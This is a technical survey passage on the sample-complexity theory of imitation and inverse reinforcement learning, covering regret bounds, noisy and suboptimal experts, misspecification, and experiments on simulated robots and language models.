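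Expert resets can also fail if the learner's policy class doesn't contain the expert's policy. The learner may be unable to reach the expert's states, or to continue from them as the expert would, so practising there is of little use. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) gives a condition under which IRL with expert resets still avoids errors that grow as H². The condition is an approximate form of policy completeness. Full policy completeness requires that improving a policy in the class never leads outside it, which Li describes as a particularly stringent assumption.

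### Using expert data without resets

Many real systems can't start from an arbitrary state. Wu and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to do a backflip, which can't be placed in mid-air halfway through. Ren and colleagues therefore propose training the policy on a mixture of the learner's own episodes and the demonstrations. If their algorithm HyPE trains the policy for M steps per round, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert is on the order of H²/√M, so keeping it below ε takes on the order of H⁴/ε² training steps. A related algorithm, HyPER, fits a model of the environment to the mixed data and performs the expert resets inside the model.

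HyPE's guarantee depends on strong assumptions about the environment and the value functions the learner can represent. A tree with an unrelated value at each node doesn't satisfy them. Wu and colleagues point out that adding expert data to the learner's training data may not prevent an exhaustive search of the tree, because a standard RL algorithm still tries every other path before concluding that it gives no reward.

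Wu and colleagues instead propose pessimism, the principle that RLP uses for fixed datasets. The expert never turns right in the tree, so the learner gives turning right the lowest possible value from the start and goes left without visiting the other leaves. They still let the learner run episodes and add them to the data, so that it can learn to recover from its own mistakes.

Syed and Schapire had sketched a similar idea in 2007 for unknown transitions. Their learner estimates the transitions from demonstrations alone and assumes that every state-action pair the expert rarely visits leads to a dead state. It then plays the game inside this model, so even a dual algorithm that solves an RL problem in every round needs no interaction with the real environment. The guarantee requires on the order of S³A/ε³ demonstrations, up to logarithms, which is an enormous number for the tree. In practice,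 one demonstration would be enough there, because it shows every transition on the expert's path and the model assumes that all other actions lead to the dead state.

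## Optimistic exploration and regret bounds in imitation

A pessimistic learner stays close to what the expert demonstrated, while an optimistic learner assumes that any action it has rarely tried may be excellent, so it tries the action and finds out where it leads. Optimism lets the learner solve the imitation game in a number of episodes polynomial in S, A and H, with only episode access and no prior knowledge of the transitions. This is consistent with the exponential lower bound for the tree, because S is about 1.5 trillion there.

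### Regret against the expert

Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, study a learner that receives N demonstrations and then runs K episodes, choosing a policy πₖ for each one. Its regret is

max over r of Σₖ [V(expert; r) − V(πₖ; r)],

where V is the expected total reward of an episode and r can be any reward between 0 and 1 for each state, action and step. (The paper uses costs instead of rewards, which only reverses the signs.) Ordinary RL compares the learner with the best policy. Without a known reward nobody can say which policy is best, so the expert takes its place.

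The same r applies to all K episodes, so gains and losses can cancel. Suppose the expert plays a at the fork four times in five. Over ten episodes, the learner plays a in eight and b in two, and behaves like the expert in the rooms. Under the left-room reward, the learner beats the expert by 0.1 in each of the eight episodes and falls short by 0.4 in each of the other two, so the differences sum to zero. They also sum to zero under every other reward, although none of the learner's policies matches the expert's.

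The learner turns low regret into a near-expert policy by keeping all K policies and picking one at random at the start of each new episode. Under any reward in the class, the expected loss of this mixture is the average of the K losses, which is at most the regret divided by K. A regret of 2,000 after 20,000 episodes therefore guarantees a loss of at most 0.1. If the regret is at most C√K, then C²/ε² episodes are enough for a loss of at most ε. The guarantee covers the mixture but not the last policy on its own.

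Regret also counts the losses during training, which matters for a car that learns on real roads. Algorithms that explore to learn the reward itself, such as AceIRL, have no bound on these losses.

### Online apprenticeship learning

In the primal and dual algorithms, one player gives a best response in every round. Shani and colleagues make both of them no-regret players, and each takes one small step per episode:

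- The learner runs its current policy for one episode.
- It computes the policy's Q-function with a backward pass through its estimate of the transitions, after adding an optimism bonus to the reward.
- It multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ), where η is a small step size, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.
- The reward player raises the reward wherever the expert goes more often than the learner and lowers it wherever the expert goes less often, keeping every reward between 0 and 1.

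Suppose that at the original fork, all rewards start at zero and the learner chooses at random. The expert always plays a at the fork and the learner plays it half the time, so the reward for a there rises by half the reward player's step size. The reward for a in the left room rises by the same amount, because the expert plays a in that room in 75% of episodes and the learner does in 25%. All other rewards stay at zero.

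The policy changes in small steps, which keep the players from cycling. With the paper's step size and K = 10,000, the probability of action a takes about 750 episodes to rise from 50% to 90% when its Q-value is 0.5 higher than that of action b.

For a state, action and step with n earlier visits, the bonus is

√(4H²Sℓ/n), where ℓ = log(3H²SAK/δ).

At the fork, with K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bonus exceeds the highest possible total reward of 2 for the first 198 visits and falls to 0.1 after about 79,000. The bonus is large enough to offset errors in the estimated transitions, so with high probability the learner doesn't undervalue an action just because it has few samples. The learner may overvalue an action, but it is then more likely to choose that action, and each visit shrinks the bonus.

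Shani and colleagues emphasise that their algorithm avoids solving an RL problem in every round. In the tabular setting this saves little computation, because evaluating a policy takes about as many operations as finding the best one. The saving is larger with neural networks, when one gradient step replaces a full training run.

### What each term of the bound pays for

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most on the order of

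√(H⁴S²AK) + √(H³SAK²/N),

ignoring logarithms. The first term is the cost of not knowing the transitions. The bonuses add up in the same way as AceIRL's confidence widths, to at most about HS√(AK) for each of the H steps. The reward player's regret has the same order, because it uses the estimated transitions to work out how often the learner visits each state. If it knew these frequencies exactly, its own steps would add only about H√(SAK).

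The second term comes from having only N demonstrations. The reward player compares the learner with the demonstrations instead of with the expert, and the resulting error recurs in every episode, so the term grows in proportion to K. Further exploration can't remove it.

The bound requires on the order of H⁴S²A/ε² episodes and H³SA/ε² demonstrations for the mixture to be within ε of the expert. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and ε = 1, which is 5% of the largest possible total reward, this comes to 64 million episodes and 320,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants. Cloning a deterministic expert to the same average loss takes about 1,500 demonstrations and no interaction. Shani and colleagues point out that their theorem holds for any number of demonstrations, but with fewer than HSA (800 in this example), the demonstration term alone exceeds the largest possible loss. Part of the problem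 is loose analysis, since bounding the demonstration error separately at each step would save a factor of H.

An algorithm that explores can still need fewer demonstrations than cloning. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* lists a later algorithm, MB-TAIL, that needs on the order of H^(3/2)S/ε demonstrations from a deterministic expert and H³S²A/ε² episodes. MIMIC-MD needs the same number of demonstrations when it is given the transitions, so the episodes make up for not having them.

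Whether an imitator should explore depends on how much expert data it has. In 2005, Abbeel and Ng argued that a learner doesn't have to explore deliberately if it observes the reward. Their guarantee requires on the order of 1/ε³ demonstrations, enough to estimate the transitions accurately wherever the expert goes. With fewer demonstrations, the learner may reach states it knows almost nothing about.

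Shani and colleagues tested their algorithm with and without bonuses in a small environment, averaging over 400 random seeds. Regret was consistently lower with bonuses, even when the learner used the demonstrations to initialise its transition estimates. Starting from a cloned policy also helped, although cloning alone was enough when demonstrations were plentiful. Their neural-network version did well on simulated robots with 10 demonstrations, but it implements the general scheme without bonuses, so those results don't test optimism.

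### Replacing states with features

When states are camera images, the learner may never see the same state twice, and visit counts are useless. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, replace the number of states with a number of features. They assume a linear MDP, in which every state-action pair has a known list φ(s, a) of d features, and

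P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · m(s′) and r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · w,

where the learner knows neither m nor w. Any environment with finitely many states fits this form if each state-action pair has its own feature, but then d = SA and nothing is gained. The assumption helps when many pairs share features. It doesn't help with the tree, where every action leads to a different node.

There is no fixed horizon. After each step the episode continues with probability γ, so its average length is 1/(1 − γ).

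The bonus is now β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where β is a constant and Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all pairs visited so far. If each pair has its own feature, this equals β/√(n + 1) after n visits, much like the earlier bonus. If pairs share features, visiting one also reduces the bonus for the others.

On its own, this bonus can make the value estimates grow without limit, because each new estimate builds on an older one that already contains bonuses. Most algorithms cap the estimates, but to reproduce a capped policy the learner has to store its entire history of estimates and bonuses. Moulin and colleagues borrow a different idea from an older algorithm called Rmax. They add an imaginary state that pays the maximum reward forever. In the learner's calculations, though never in reality, each action leads there with probability

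p = σ(α × bonus − ω),

where α and ω are constants and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. For a poorly explored action, p is close to 1 and the learner simply assumes the highest possible value. For a well-explored action, p is close to 0 and the learner uses its ordinary estimate plus the bonus. Describing a policy then takes only a list of d numbers and a d-by-d matrix.

The regret bound holds even if an opponent changes the reward after every episode, so the algorithm can serve as the policy player in an imitation game.

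### Imitating without seeing the expert's actions

The imitation version, FRA-IL, doesn't need the expert's actions. It learns from the features that determine the reward, recorded at sampled moments of the expert's behaviour. If the reward depends only on the state, these features reveal nothing about the actions. For example, a video of a car shows how the car moved but not how the driver used the pedals.

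After each episode, the reward player compares the expert's average features with the features of one state-action pair sampled from the learner's policy. It moves the reward weights w a small step in the direction of the difference, keeping them within an allowed set. W is the largest Euclidean length of any weight vector in this set.

Moulin and colleagues prove an upper bound for this algorithm and lower bounds for every algorithm that learns from features alone. The table omits constants and most logarithmic factors.

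| Resource | Enough for FRA-IL | Necessary in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Expert samples | W²/((1 − γ)²ε²) | W²/((1 − γ)²ε²) |
| The learner's own episodes | d³ log(A)/((1 − γ)^(9/2)ε²) | d/((1 − γ)²ε²) |

The paper calls the second row "interactions", but the row counts episodes. Both bounds are larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) when counted in steps.

The upper bound on expert samples doesn't depend on d, the number of features. If every feature vector has length at most 1, the average of n samples has a Euclidean error of about 1/√n for any d. With a reward weight vector of length W, this becomes an error of about W/√n per step, or W/((1 − γ)√n) in total value. Setting this equal to ε and solving for n gives the bound.

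For d = 10 and γ = 0.95, the bounds on episodes differ by a factor of about 180,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Much of this gap comes from how the theorem combines two terms. The underlying regret bound supports a smaller bound on episodes, the sum of d³/(1 − γ)³ and d log(A)/(1 − γ)^(9/2), divided by ε², which reduces the factor to about 3,800. An earlier algorithm for the same setting needed on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) allows models more general than linear ones, but its regret grows as K^(2/3), which corresponds to 1/ε³ episodes.

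### Why the learner must interact

Suppose the learner sees only that the expert at the fork reaches the left room in 75% of episodes. The learner doesn't know whether a or b usually leads left, and both possibilities would produce the same data. If it plays a with probability p, its loss under the left-room reward is (1 − p)/2 in one case and p/2 in the other. One of these is at least 1/4, no matter how much expert data the learner has. Trying each action a few times would probably reveal which one usually leads left, and so would seeing the expert's action once.

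The first lower bound uses a harder version of this problem. The reward is 1 per step in a good state and 0 in a bad state. In the good state, one of A actions is slightly less likely than the others to lead to the bad state, and the expert always takes it. The learner knows exactly how often the expert is in each state but can't tell from this which action is special. If choosing wrongly lowers the total value by ε, the special action lowers the probability of leaving the good state by only about (1 − γ)²ε. Detecting such a small difference takes on the order of 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) tries of each action. Multiplying by A and dividing by the average episode length gives A/((1 − γ)²ε²) episodes. This environment has d = 2A + 2 features.

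Imitation without any interaction is therefore impossible in general when the learner can't see the expert's actions and doesn't know the transitions. The guarantees for behavioural cloning show that it is possible when the learner observes the actions, and in this construction a single observed action would be enough.

### Why the learner needs more expert data

For the other lower bound, the learner knows the transitions but not which of two states gives reward W per step. The expert knows which one, but its actions have little effect on where it ends up. It spends slightly more than half its time in the first state if that state is the rewarding one, and divides its time equally if the second is. A difference of about (1 − γ)ε/W in these fractions is enough for the wrong choice to lower the learner's return by ε, so the learner needs on the order of W²/((1 − γ)²ε²) samples to tell the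 two cases apart.

The expert in this example is deterministic. When the learner observes the actions of a deterministic expert, the number of demonstrations needed to imitate it grows only as 1/ε. Hiding the actions therefore raises the rate to 1/ε², even when the learner knows the transitions.

Moulin and colleagues describe their expert-sample bound as optimal in all parameters. This is true only if rewards can be as large as W. If no state can have a reward above 1, their construction gives a lower bound of 1/((1 − γ)²ε²), without W². With one feature per state, W² can be as large as S, so a gap of up to a factor of S remains. The constants in the upper and lower bounds also differ greatly. For γ = 0.95, W = 1 and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is about 9 samples, while the proof of the upper bound requires about 69 million samples to keep the demonstration error alone below 0.1 with δ = 0.05.

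### Faster rates for a penalised game

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, obtain a rate of 1/ε for both demonstrations and episodes, even when the expert randomises. They add penalties to the game for large rewards and for policies that differ from a reference policy, such as one that acts at random. With these penalties, the loss from a small error in a player's choice is only about the square of that error.

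The target is a pair of strategies in the penalised game where neither player could gain more than ε by changing its own strategy. Zhou and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict the 1/ε² lower bounds, which concern the actual loss relative to the expert. The penalties can add to that loss in proportion to their strength, so to guarantee a loss on the order of ε, the learner would have to weaken them in proportion to ε. The bounds on demonstrations and episodes are inversely proportional to the strength of the penalties, so both would then return to 1/ε².

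### Low regret does not identify the reward

A learner can have zero regret without any information about which compatible reward the expert has. Because it never observes the reward, it behaves the same way at the fork whether the true reward is the left-room, habit, mixed or zero reward, and its regret can be low in all four cases.

The rewards that appear during training are not estimates of the true reward. In the example above, the reward player's first step rewarded a at the fork, although the left-room reward is zero there. When the learner matches the expert, the reward player has no difference between them to act on, so the reward stops changing. If the learner starts with exactly the expert's policy and the demonstrations are perfectly representative, the reward never changes from its initial value. A regret bound therefore gives no guarantee for an agent that plans with the final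 reward after the odds at the fork change.

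## Noisy and suboptimal experts

Most of the bounds so far assume an optimal expert. People make mistakes, and a learner that treats those mistakes as optimal choices will draw wrong conclusions about the reward. But mistakes can be informative if the learner knows how they depend on the reward. It can then use their frequency to infer how much worse the other actions are than the best one, whereas an optimal expert's choices show only which action is best.

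### Reading rewards from choice probabilities

The action probabilities π(a | s) of a Boltzmann-rational expert are proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), with reliability β. Dividing the probabilities of two actions and taking the logarithm gives

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = (1/β) log(π(a | s) / π(b | s)).

Suppose β is 4 and the expert plays a at the fork in 88.1% of episodes. The logarithm of 0.881/0.119 is 2, so a is better than b by 2/4 = 0.5, which matches the left-room reward. The expert would play a 98.2% of the time under the habit reward and 50% under the mixed reward. An optimal expert could play a every time under all three rewards.

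This also sharpens the explicit formula for feasible rewards, r = V − E[V′] − c, which leaves the size of an optimal expert's penalties c open. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, the penalty is

c(s, a) = (1/β) log(highest action probability in s / π(a | s)),

which is 0 for a and 0.5 for b in the example. If the learner knows the transitions and β, only the values V remain free. Changing them while keeping the penalties fixed is called potential shaping. At the fork, the three inequalities on six reward numbers become three equations, so some ambiguity remains. For example, a reward of 1 for the left room and a reward of 1/2 for playing a at the fork produce exactly the same behaviour.

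Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove the corresponding result for an expert that maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy (randomness) of its choices. Its action probabilities have the same exponential form, with λ in place of 1/β and future entropy bonuses included in Q. With a discount factor γ, the compatible rewards are exactly

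r(s, a) = f(s) + λ log π(a | s) − γE[f(s′)],

where f can be any function of the state with a finite mean square.

Shaping doesn't change how policies compare in the same environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that a user who only wants to compare policies in that environment can use log π(a | s) as the reward. At the fork, under the reward λ log π with λ = 1/4, always playing a correctly scores 0.5 higher than always playing b. But this reward is a graded version of the habit reward, so a still scores higher after the odds are swapped.

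Choices alone don't determine β either. If β were 8 instead of 4, the same behaviour would imply half the difference, 0.25. A wrong β rescales the reward but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

### Why the squared error can fall as 1/n

The estimate of the 0.5 difference is typically off by about 0.024 with 1,000 demonstrations at the fork, and by about 0.008 with 10,000. The error falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so the squared error falls as 1/n.

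*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends this to rewards that are linear in d features. The learner knows the transitions and looks for the reward that minimises the gap between the best achievable entropy-regularised value and the reward the demonstrations collected. The demonstrations affect this gap only through their average features, which have an error of about 1/√n. This error shifts the best-fitting weights by about 1/√n. As in the active choice of environments, the entropy bonus makes the excess loss proportional to the square of that shift, so the loss is on the order of 1/n, compared with 1/√n in earlier analyses.

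The same rate applies to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectory distributions, which measures how much they differ. The theorem holds only if every direction of the reward weights affects behaviour and n exceeds a threshold that rises as the curvature shrinks.

The table compares this result with two others that reach a similar rate. It omits logarithms and factors for coverage, mixing and the discount.

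| Work | Target | Data and prior knowledge | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | The weights of d reward features | n expert trajectories; known transitions and λ | λd/n when transitions are deterministic and the model is right |
| Belomestny and colleagues | The compatible reward with the smallest mean square | One expert trajectory of N steps; known transitions and λ in the main theorem | λ²D/N for a policy class of dimension D that contains the expert's policy |
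| *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* | The compatible reward that meets a given normalisation | n observed transitions; known λ | 1/n for fixed function classes that fit exactly |

For deterministic transitions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a matching lower bound. When transitions are random, their learner can discard useful information. Suppose the only features at the fork are the two rooms. The learner then infers the expert's preference from how often the expert ends up in the left room, which also depends on the random transitions. In the example above, it needs about eight times as many demonstrations as a learner that fits the action probabilities directly. But when transitions are random, fitting them directly is generally a non-convex problem. Whether any algorithm is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable in this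 setting is an open question.

Belomestny and colleagues first estimate the expert's policy by maximum likelihood, then subtract the part of λ log π that shaping can explain. They assume that the expert's trajectory quickly becomes nearly independent of its starting state and that every action has some minimum probability. If the Q-function is known only to be smooth, the error falls more slowly. For a function of four variables with two degrees of smoothness, the squared error falls as 1/√N, and a lower bound for a closely related target has the same order.

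Fast convergence to this target doesn't imply fast convergence to the expert's own reward. In an undiscounted version of the fork, the smallest compatible reward is about 0.45 higher for a than for b at the fork, but only 0.11 higher for the left room than for the right. An agent that plans with this reward after the odds are swapped chooses a, even if the expert's true reward is the left-room reward.

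The classification approach needs a normalisation from outside the choice data. An older method, DeepPQR, requires a reference action whose reward is known in every state. If the user assumes that b always has reward 0, the fork's recovered reward is 1/2 for playing a, which is wrong if the left-room reward is true. The classification approach can also use the average reward in each state, which can come from a second dataset that records outcomes but not actions. In the fork, these averages are 0 at the start, 1 in the left room and 0 in the right, and using them recovers the left-room reward exactly. In a simulation with 20 actions, a second dataset of 5,000 trajectories lowered the approach's mean squared error from 0.44 to 0.21.

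All of these results require the expert to make enough mistakes. With β = 4 and a difference of 2 between the actions, the expert plays b about once in 3,000 choices, so most datasets of a few hundred choices don't include b at all. The error bound for the classification approach grows as one over the square root of the smallest action probability. As the expert approaches optimality, the learner is left with only the original inequalities.

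The 1/n rate is consistent with the 1/ε² lower bound for matching the value of an expert that sometimes chooses worse actions, because a KL divergence of 1/n can still correspond to a difference in value on the order of 1/√n.

### Adding suboptimal experts with known gaps

A learner can also use imperfect experts without modelling how they choose actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the learner observes one optimal expert and several others. For each of the others, the learner knows a bound ξ on how far the expert's value falls below optimal from any state.

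Suppose that a second expert at the fork always plays b and has a gap of 0.5. The optimal expert shows that the penalty for b is at least 0, and the second expert shows that it is at most 0.5. This rules out the habit reward, which has a penalty of 1, but not the left-room reward. In general, each additional expert adds linear constraints that limit the total discounted penalty it can incur from any starting state. An additional expert helps only if it takes actions that the optimal expert avoids and its gap is small enough to rule out some rewards.

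These constraints limit how bad an action can be, but they don't determine why it is bad. If playing a at the fork earns a reward of u and the left room earns w, the constraints bound u + w/2 but don't determine the sign of u − w/2, which matters once the odds are swapped.

The smaller feasible set can take more samples to estimate. If an expert plays b 1% of the time and has a gap of 0.005, the penalty for b is at most 0.005/0.01 = 0.5. If the learner estimates the frequency as 0.8%, the estimated limit rises to 0.625. Estimating a frequency of 1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 observations.

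Poiani and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. With simulator access to the environment and to all the experts, the learner needs at least on the order of the larger of

SA(log(1/δ) + S) / ((1 − γ)²ε²) and q²S log(1/δ) / (π_min ε²)

queries to estimate the feasible set to within a Hausdorff distance of ε. The first term is the requirement for a single optimal expert. In the second, π_min is the smallest probability with which a suboptimal expert plays any of its actions, and q is the largest gap divided by π_min, which must be below 1. Sampling every state and action equally often matches the bound, up to logarithms, when q is at most 1.

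The extra term is often small. For 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, it exceeds the first term only if π_min is below about 1/5,000, ignoring constants. However, each query in this model returns an action from every expert but counts only once. If each expert's actions count separately, the second term becomes a minimum number of samples from each suboptimal expert.

### Learning without any optimal demonstrator

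Kim and colleagues do not require an optimal expert. Each demonstrator has a declared gap, an upper limit on its loss, and the learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its gap. These conditions are again linear constraints.

Several imperfect demonstrators can together reveal more than any one of them. Suppose an episode starts at one of three junctions with equal probability, and the right action there earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. Each of three demonstrators makes a mistake at a different junction, so each loses 1/3 on average. Suppose the declared gaps are also 1/3. If we reverse the reward at the first junction, the demonstrator that errs at the second is now wrong at two junctions and loses 2/3, so the learner can rule this reward out. The learner can rule out every other combination of reversals in the same way. With only two junctions and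 two demonstrators, reversing both would leave each demonstrator with one mistake, so the learner couldn't rule out the reversed reward. In both cases, the learner can't rule out weaker rewards, such as one that gives 1/3 for one wrong action and 0 for everything else.

The theory assumes that the declared gaps are true under every reward in the set to be recovered. Declaring too large a gap leaves more rewards in the set, while declaring one that is too small excludes the true reward, no matter how many demonstrations are added. At the fork, declaring a gap of 0.4 for a demonstrator that always plays b rules out the left-room reward. When the gaps are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest treating them as tuning parameters.

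If the gaps are valid, adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set or removes a target reward from it. Kim and colleagues also show that, under any reward in the set, the true optimal policy loses at most the distance between its visit frequencies and those of some mixture of the demonstrators, plus that mixture's average gap. This guarantee is strong only if a mixture comes close to optimal behaviour and the gaps are small.

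Another theorem is meant for demonstrators that are all far from optimal. To exclude a reward under which the optimal policy loses more than δ, it requires that policy to outperform some demonstrator under the same reward. The optimal policy can't do so if the reward is positive only for an action it never takes and zero otherwise, because its return is then zero. The condition therefore fails unless δ is at least the highest frequency with which any policy could take that action. The demonstrators may still exclude such a reward if they also avoid the action, but this theorem does not prove it.

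The method worked well in a test where every demonstrator was poor. On a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. The optimal policy's loss under the recovered reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20. Maximum-entropy IRL, which fits one reward to the pooled data, barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because most of the data showed demonstrators ignoring shortcuts. These results and theorems concern which rewards remain possible, and they don't bound how many trajectories the learner needs from each demonstrator.

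### When the model of the expert is wrong

The fast rates for noisy experts are for convergence to the reward that the assumed model implies. If the model is wrong, that reward may differ from the expert's.

Suppose the left room is worth 1 to the expert and β is 4, but the expert mistakenly believes that a leads left with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4. It then sees an advantage of 0.2 for a and plays a 69% of the time. A learner that uses the true probabilities, and assumes that the expert does too, estimates that the left room is worth 0.4. After 10,000 demonstrations the standard error of this estimate is about 0.01, and more data would shrink it further without moving the estimate toward 1.

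Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the learner the expert's exact policy, which removes sampling error from the analysis. They find that some wrong models of the expert are harmless. If the learner only needs a reward with the right optimal policies, the Boltzmann model works for any expert that takes every action with some probability and the best actions most often. For instance, if the expert takes action a 70% of the time instead of 88.1%, the learner estimates the difference as 0.21 instead of 0.5, but still identifies a as the better action. The model in which the expert is always optimal has no comparable tolerance for experts that deviate from it.

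Skalse and Abate later obtained less reassuring results in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), which measures the distance between rewards after removing shaping and scale. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A model is ε-robust to an error if every reward that fits the expert's behaviour under the model is within ε of the true reward, whatever the true reward is.

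One of their theorems concerns the discount factor and has these conditions:

- Potential shaping with the model's own discount factor doesn't change the behaviour that the model predicts. This is true of optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised experts.
- In at least one state, the choice of action affects what happens next.
- The reward can be any function of the state, the action and the next state.

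If the learner's discount factor differs at all from the expert's, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards.

A discounted fork shows how this happens. The advantage of a is u + γw/2. If the expert's discount factor is 0.90, w = 400 and u = −179, then a is better by 1. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.91. Even if it knows w, it has to infer u = −181 to explain the same behaviour. An agent that plans with this reward and the expert's actual discount factor finds that a is worse by 1 and plays b.

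Skalse and Abate prove a similar theorem for errors in the transition probabilities. They also show that an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can correspond to a large change in the reward. An expert that plays action *a* 50.1% of the time is almost indistinguishable from one that plays it 49.9% of the time, but they have opposite preferences.

These are worst-case results, and the distance they use ignores the size of the rewards. Dividing the rewards in the discount example by 400 brings them all between −1 and 1. The learner still gets the ranking backwards, but the agent loses only 0.0025. Prior knowledge can also help. If the learner knows that only the rooms carry reward, then u is 0, and the wrong discount factor changes the estimate of w by about 1% without changing its sign. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards, using weaker distances and replacing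 the worst case with a probabilistic analysis, but they caution that a restriction helps only if it doesn't exclude the true reward.

Some evidence also suggests that better models of the expert reduce the error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues that used models of human behaviour from psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. Learning the model and the reward together from the same behaviour is limited by the impossibility result of Armstrong and Mindermann.

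A wrong model matters less if the learner only has to imitate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound on the KL divergence holds even when no reward in the class explains the expert, provided the divergence of the best-fitting reward is added to the bound. For the expert with mistaken beliefs, a value of 0.4 for the left room reproduces its behaviour at the fork exactly. But in a new environment with a penalty of 0.5 for reaching the left room, an agent that used this value would avoid the room, even though the expert values it at 1.

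## Learning human rewards at scale

Worst-case bounds don't show which sample or computational requirements dominate in a particular task. Researchers have measured some of these requirements for simulated robots, which need a lot of interaction. Language models differ because the learner knows the transitions in advance, and the difficulty lies in demonstrations, ambiguity and search.

### What expert data save in robot simulations

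Most of the robot experiments date from 2023 and 2024. They compare learners that use demonstrations only to choose the reward with learners that also use them to train the policy.

Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, made two changes to maximum-entropy IRL, which leaves the demonstrations out of its inner loop. They mixed expert data into the policy's training data. They also used the expert's next action when estimating the value of expert states, because the policy's own action can be poor early in training. The table shows how many rounds each version took to reach 70% of the expert's return, averaged over five runs.

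| Version | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 126 | 245 | 296 | 242 |
| With expert data mixed in | 83 | 234 | 160 | 129 |
| With both changes | 7 | 115 | 88 | 93 |

The two changes together made learning 2.1 times faster on HalfCheetah and 18 times faster on Hopper. By itself, mixing in expert data barely helped on HalfCheetah. On Walker, with a different IRL objective, the second change improved that objective but not the return.

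The unmodified algorithm, which uses 15,000 steps of interaction per round, reached 70% of the expert's return after about 2 to 4.4 million steps. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and a tree of that depth would have about 10³⁰¹ leaves even with only two actions per step. The robot tasks probably don't require an exhaustive search because a neural-network reward gives similar scores to similar states, so moving slightly more like the expert usually earns slightly more. In the tree, a path that is nearly right earns no more than one that is completely wrong.

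Wu and colleagues tested their pessimistic approach by using four offline RL algorithms in the inner loop. The baseline already had expert data mixed in, and success meant staying at 90% of the expert's return for five rounds. On Walker, the number of rounds needed fell from 597 to between 6 and 107, depending on the algorithm. On HalfCheetah, two of the algorithms reduced it from 92 to 48 and 12, but the other two increased it to 150 and 180. These are averages over three or four runs, and the researchers tuned the learning rates separately for each algorithm and task.

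Swamy and colleagues tested FILTER, which starts some or all training episodes from expert states, on three locomotion tasks and two large mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross (AntMaze). Each learner received 25 demonstrations in the locomotion tasks. Behavioural cloning can match the expert with that many, so they made these tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. Over ten runs, FILTER learned significantly faster than a strong IRL baseline on four of the five tasks. Starting half of the training episodes from expert states worked best for locomotion, while starting all of them there worked best in the mazes.

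The exploration problem from the theory shows up most clearly in the mazes. Ren and colleagues found that every earlier interactive method they tested there, including FILTER, scored zero. They explain that FILTER's earlier success in the mazes also depended on mixing expert data into the policy's training. Their own method, HyPE, mixes in expert data but uses no resets. It scored above zero but below cloning, and adding resets raised its score above cloning's. HyPER, which performs the resets inside a learned model, reached cloning's score with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with resets needed. In a smaller maze, Wu and colleagues' pessimistic learner reached 97% of expert performance, compared with 74% for cloning and 21% for their non-pessimistic baseline.

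All of these experiments measure how quickly a learner matches the expert in the environment where it trains. The locomotion experts were RL policies trained on a known reward. The experiments therefore don't test whether the learner has recovered what a person wants, or whether the learned reward would work in a different environment.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) makes the reward easier to inspect by writing it as program code. A person can read the code and check whether it describes a goal or, like the habit reward, only repeats what the expert did. A language model writes the code, and an evolutionary search looks for code that fits the expert's trajectories. Sapora and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, a grid world with instructions and tasks on Android phones, and report that the rewards led to strong policies.

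### Which costs disappear when the environment is text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) describes this as an MDP in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token. The environment is a tree, like the one in the exponential lower bound, but each node has one branch per token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, the tree has about 10⁴⁷⁰ leaves.

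Each action has a known result, so the learner doesn't have to estimate transitions. This removes the H³S²A/ε² term from Metelli and colleagues' bound for the feasible set. The learner can also restart freely from any partial text, so a human-written answer of 100 tokens provides 100 starting points for expert resets, which are hard to arrange for a physical robot.

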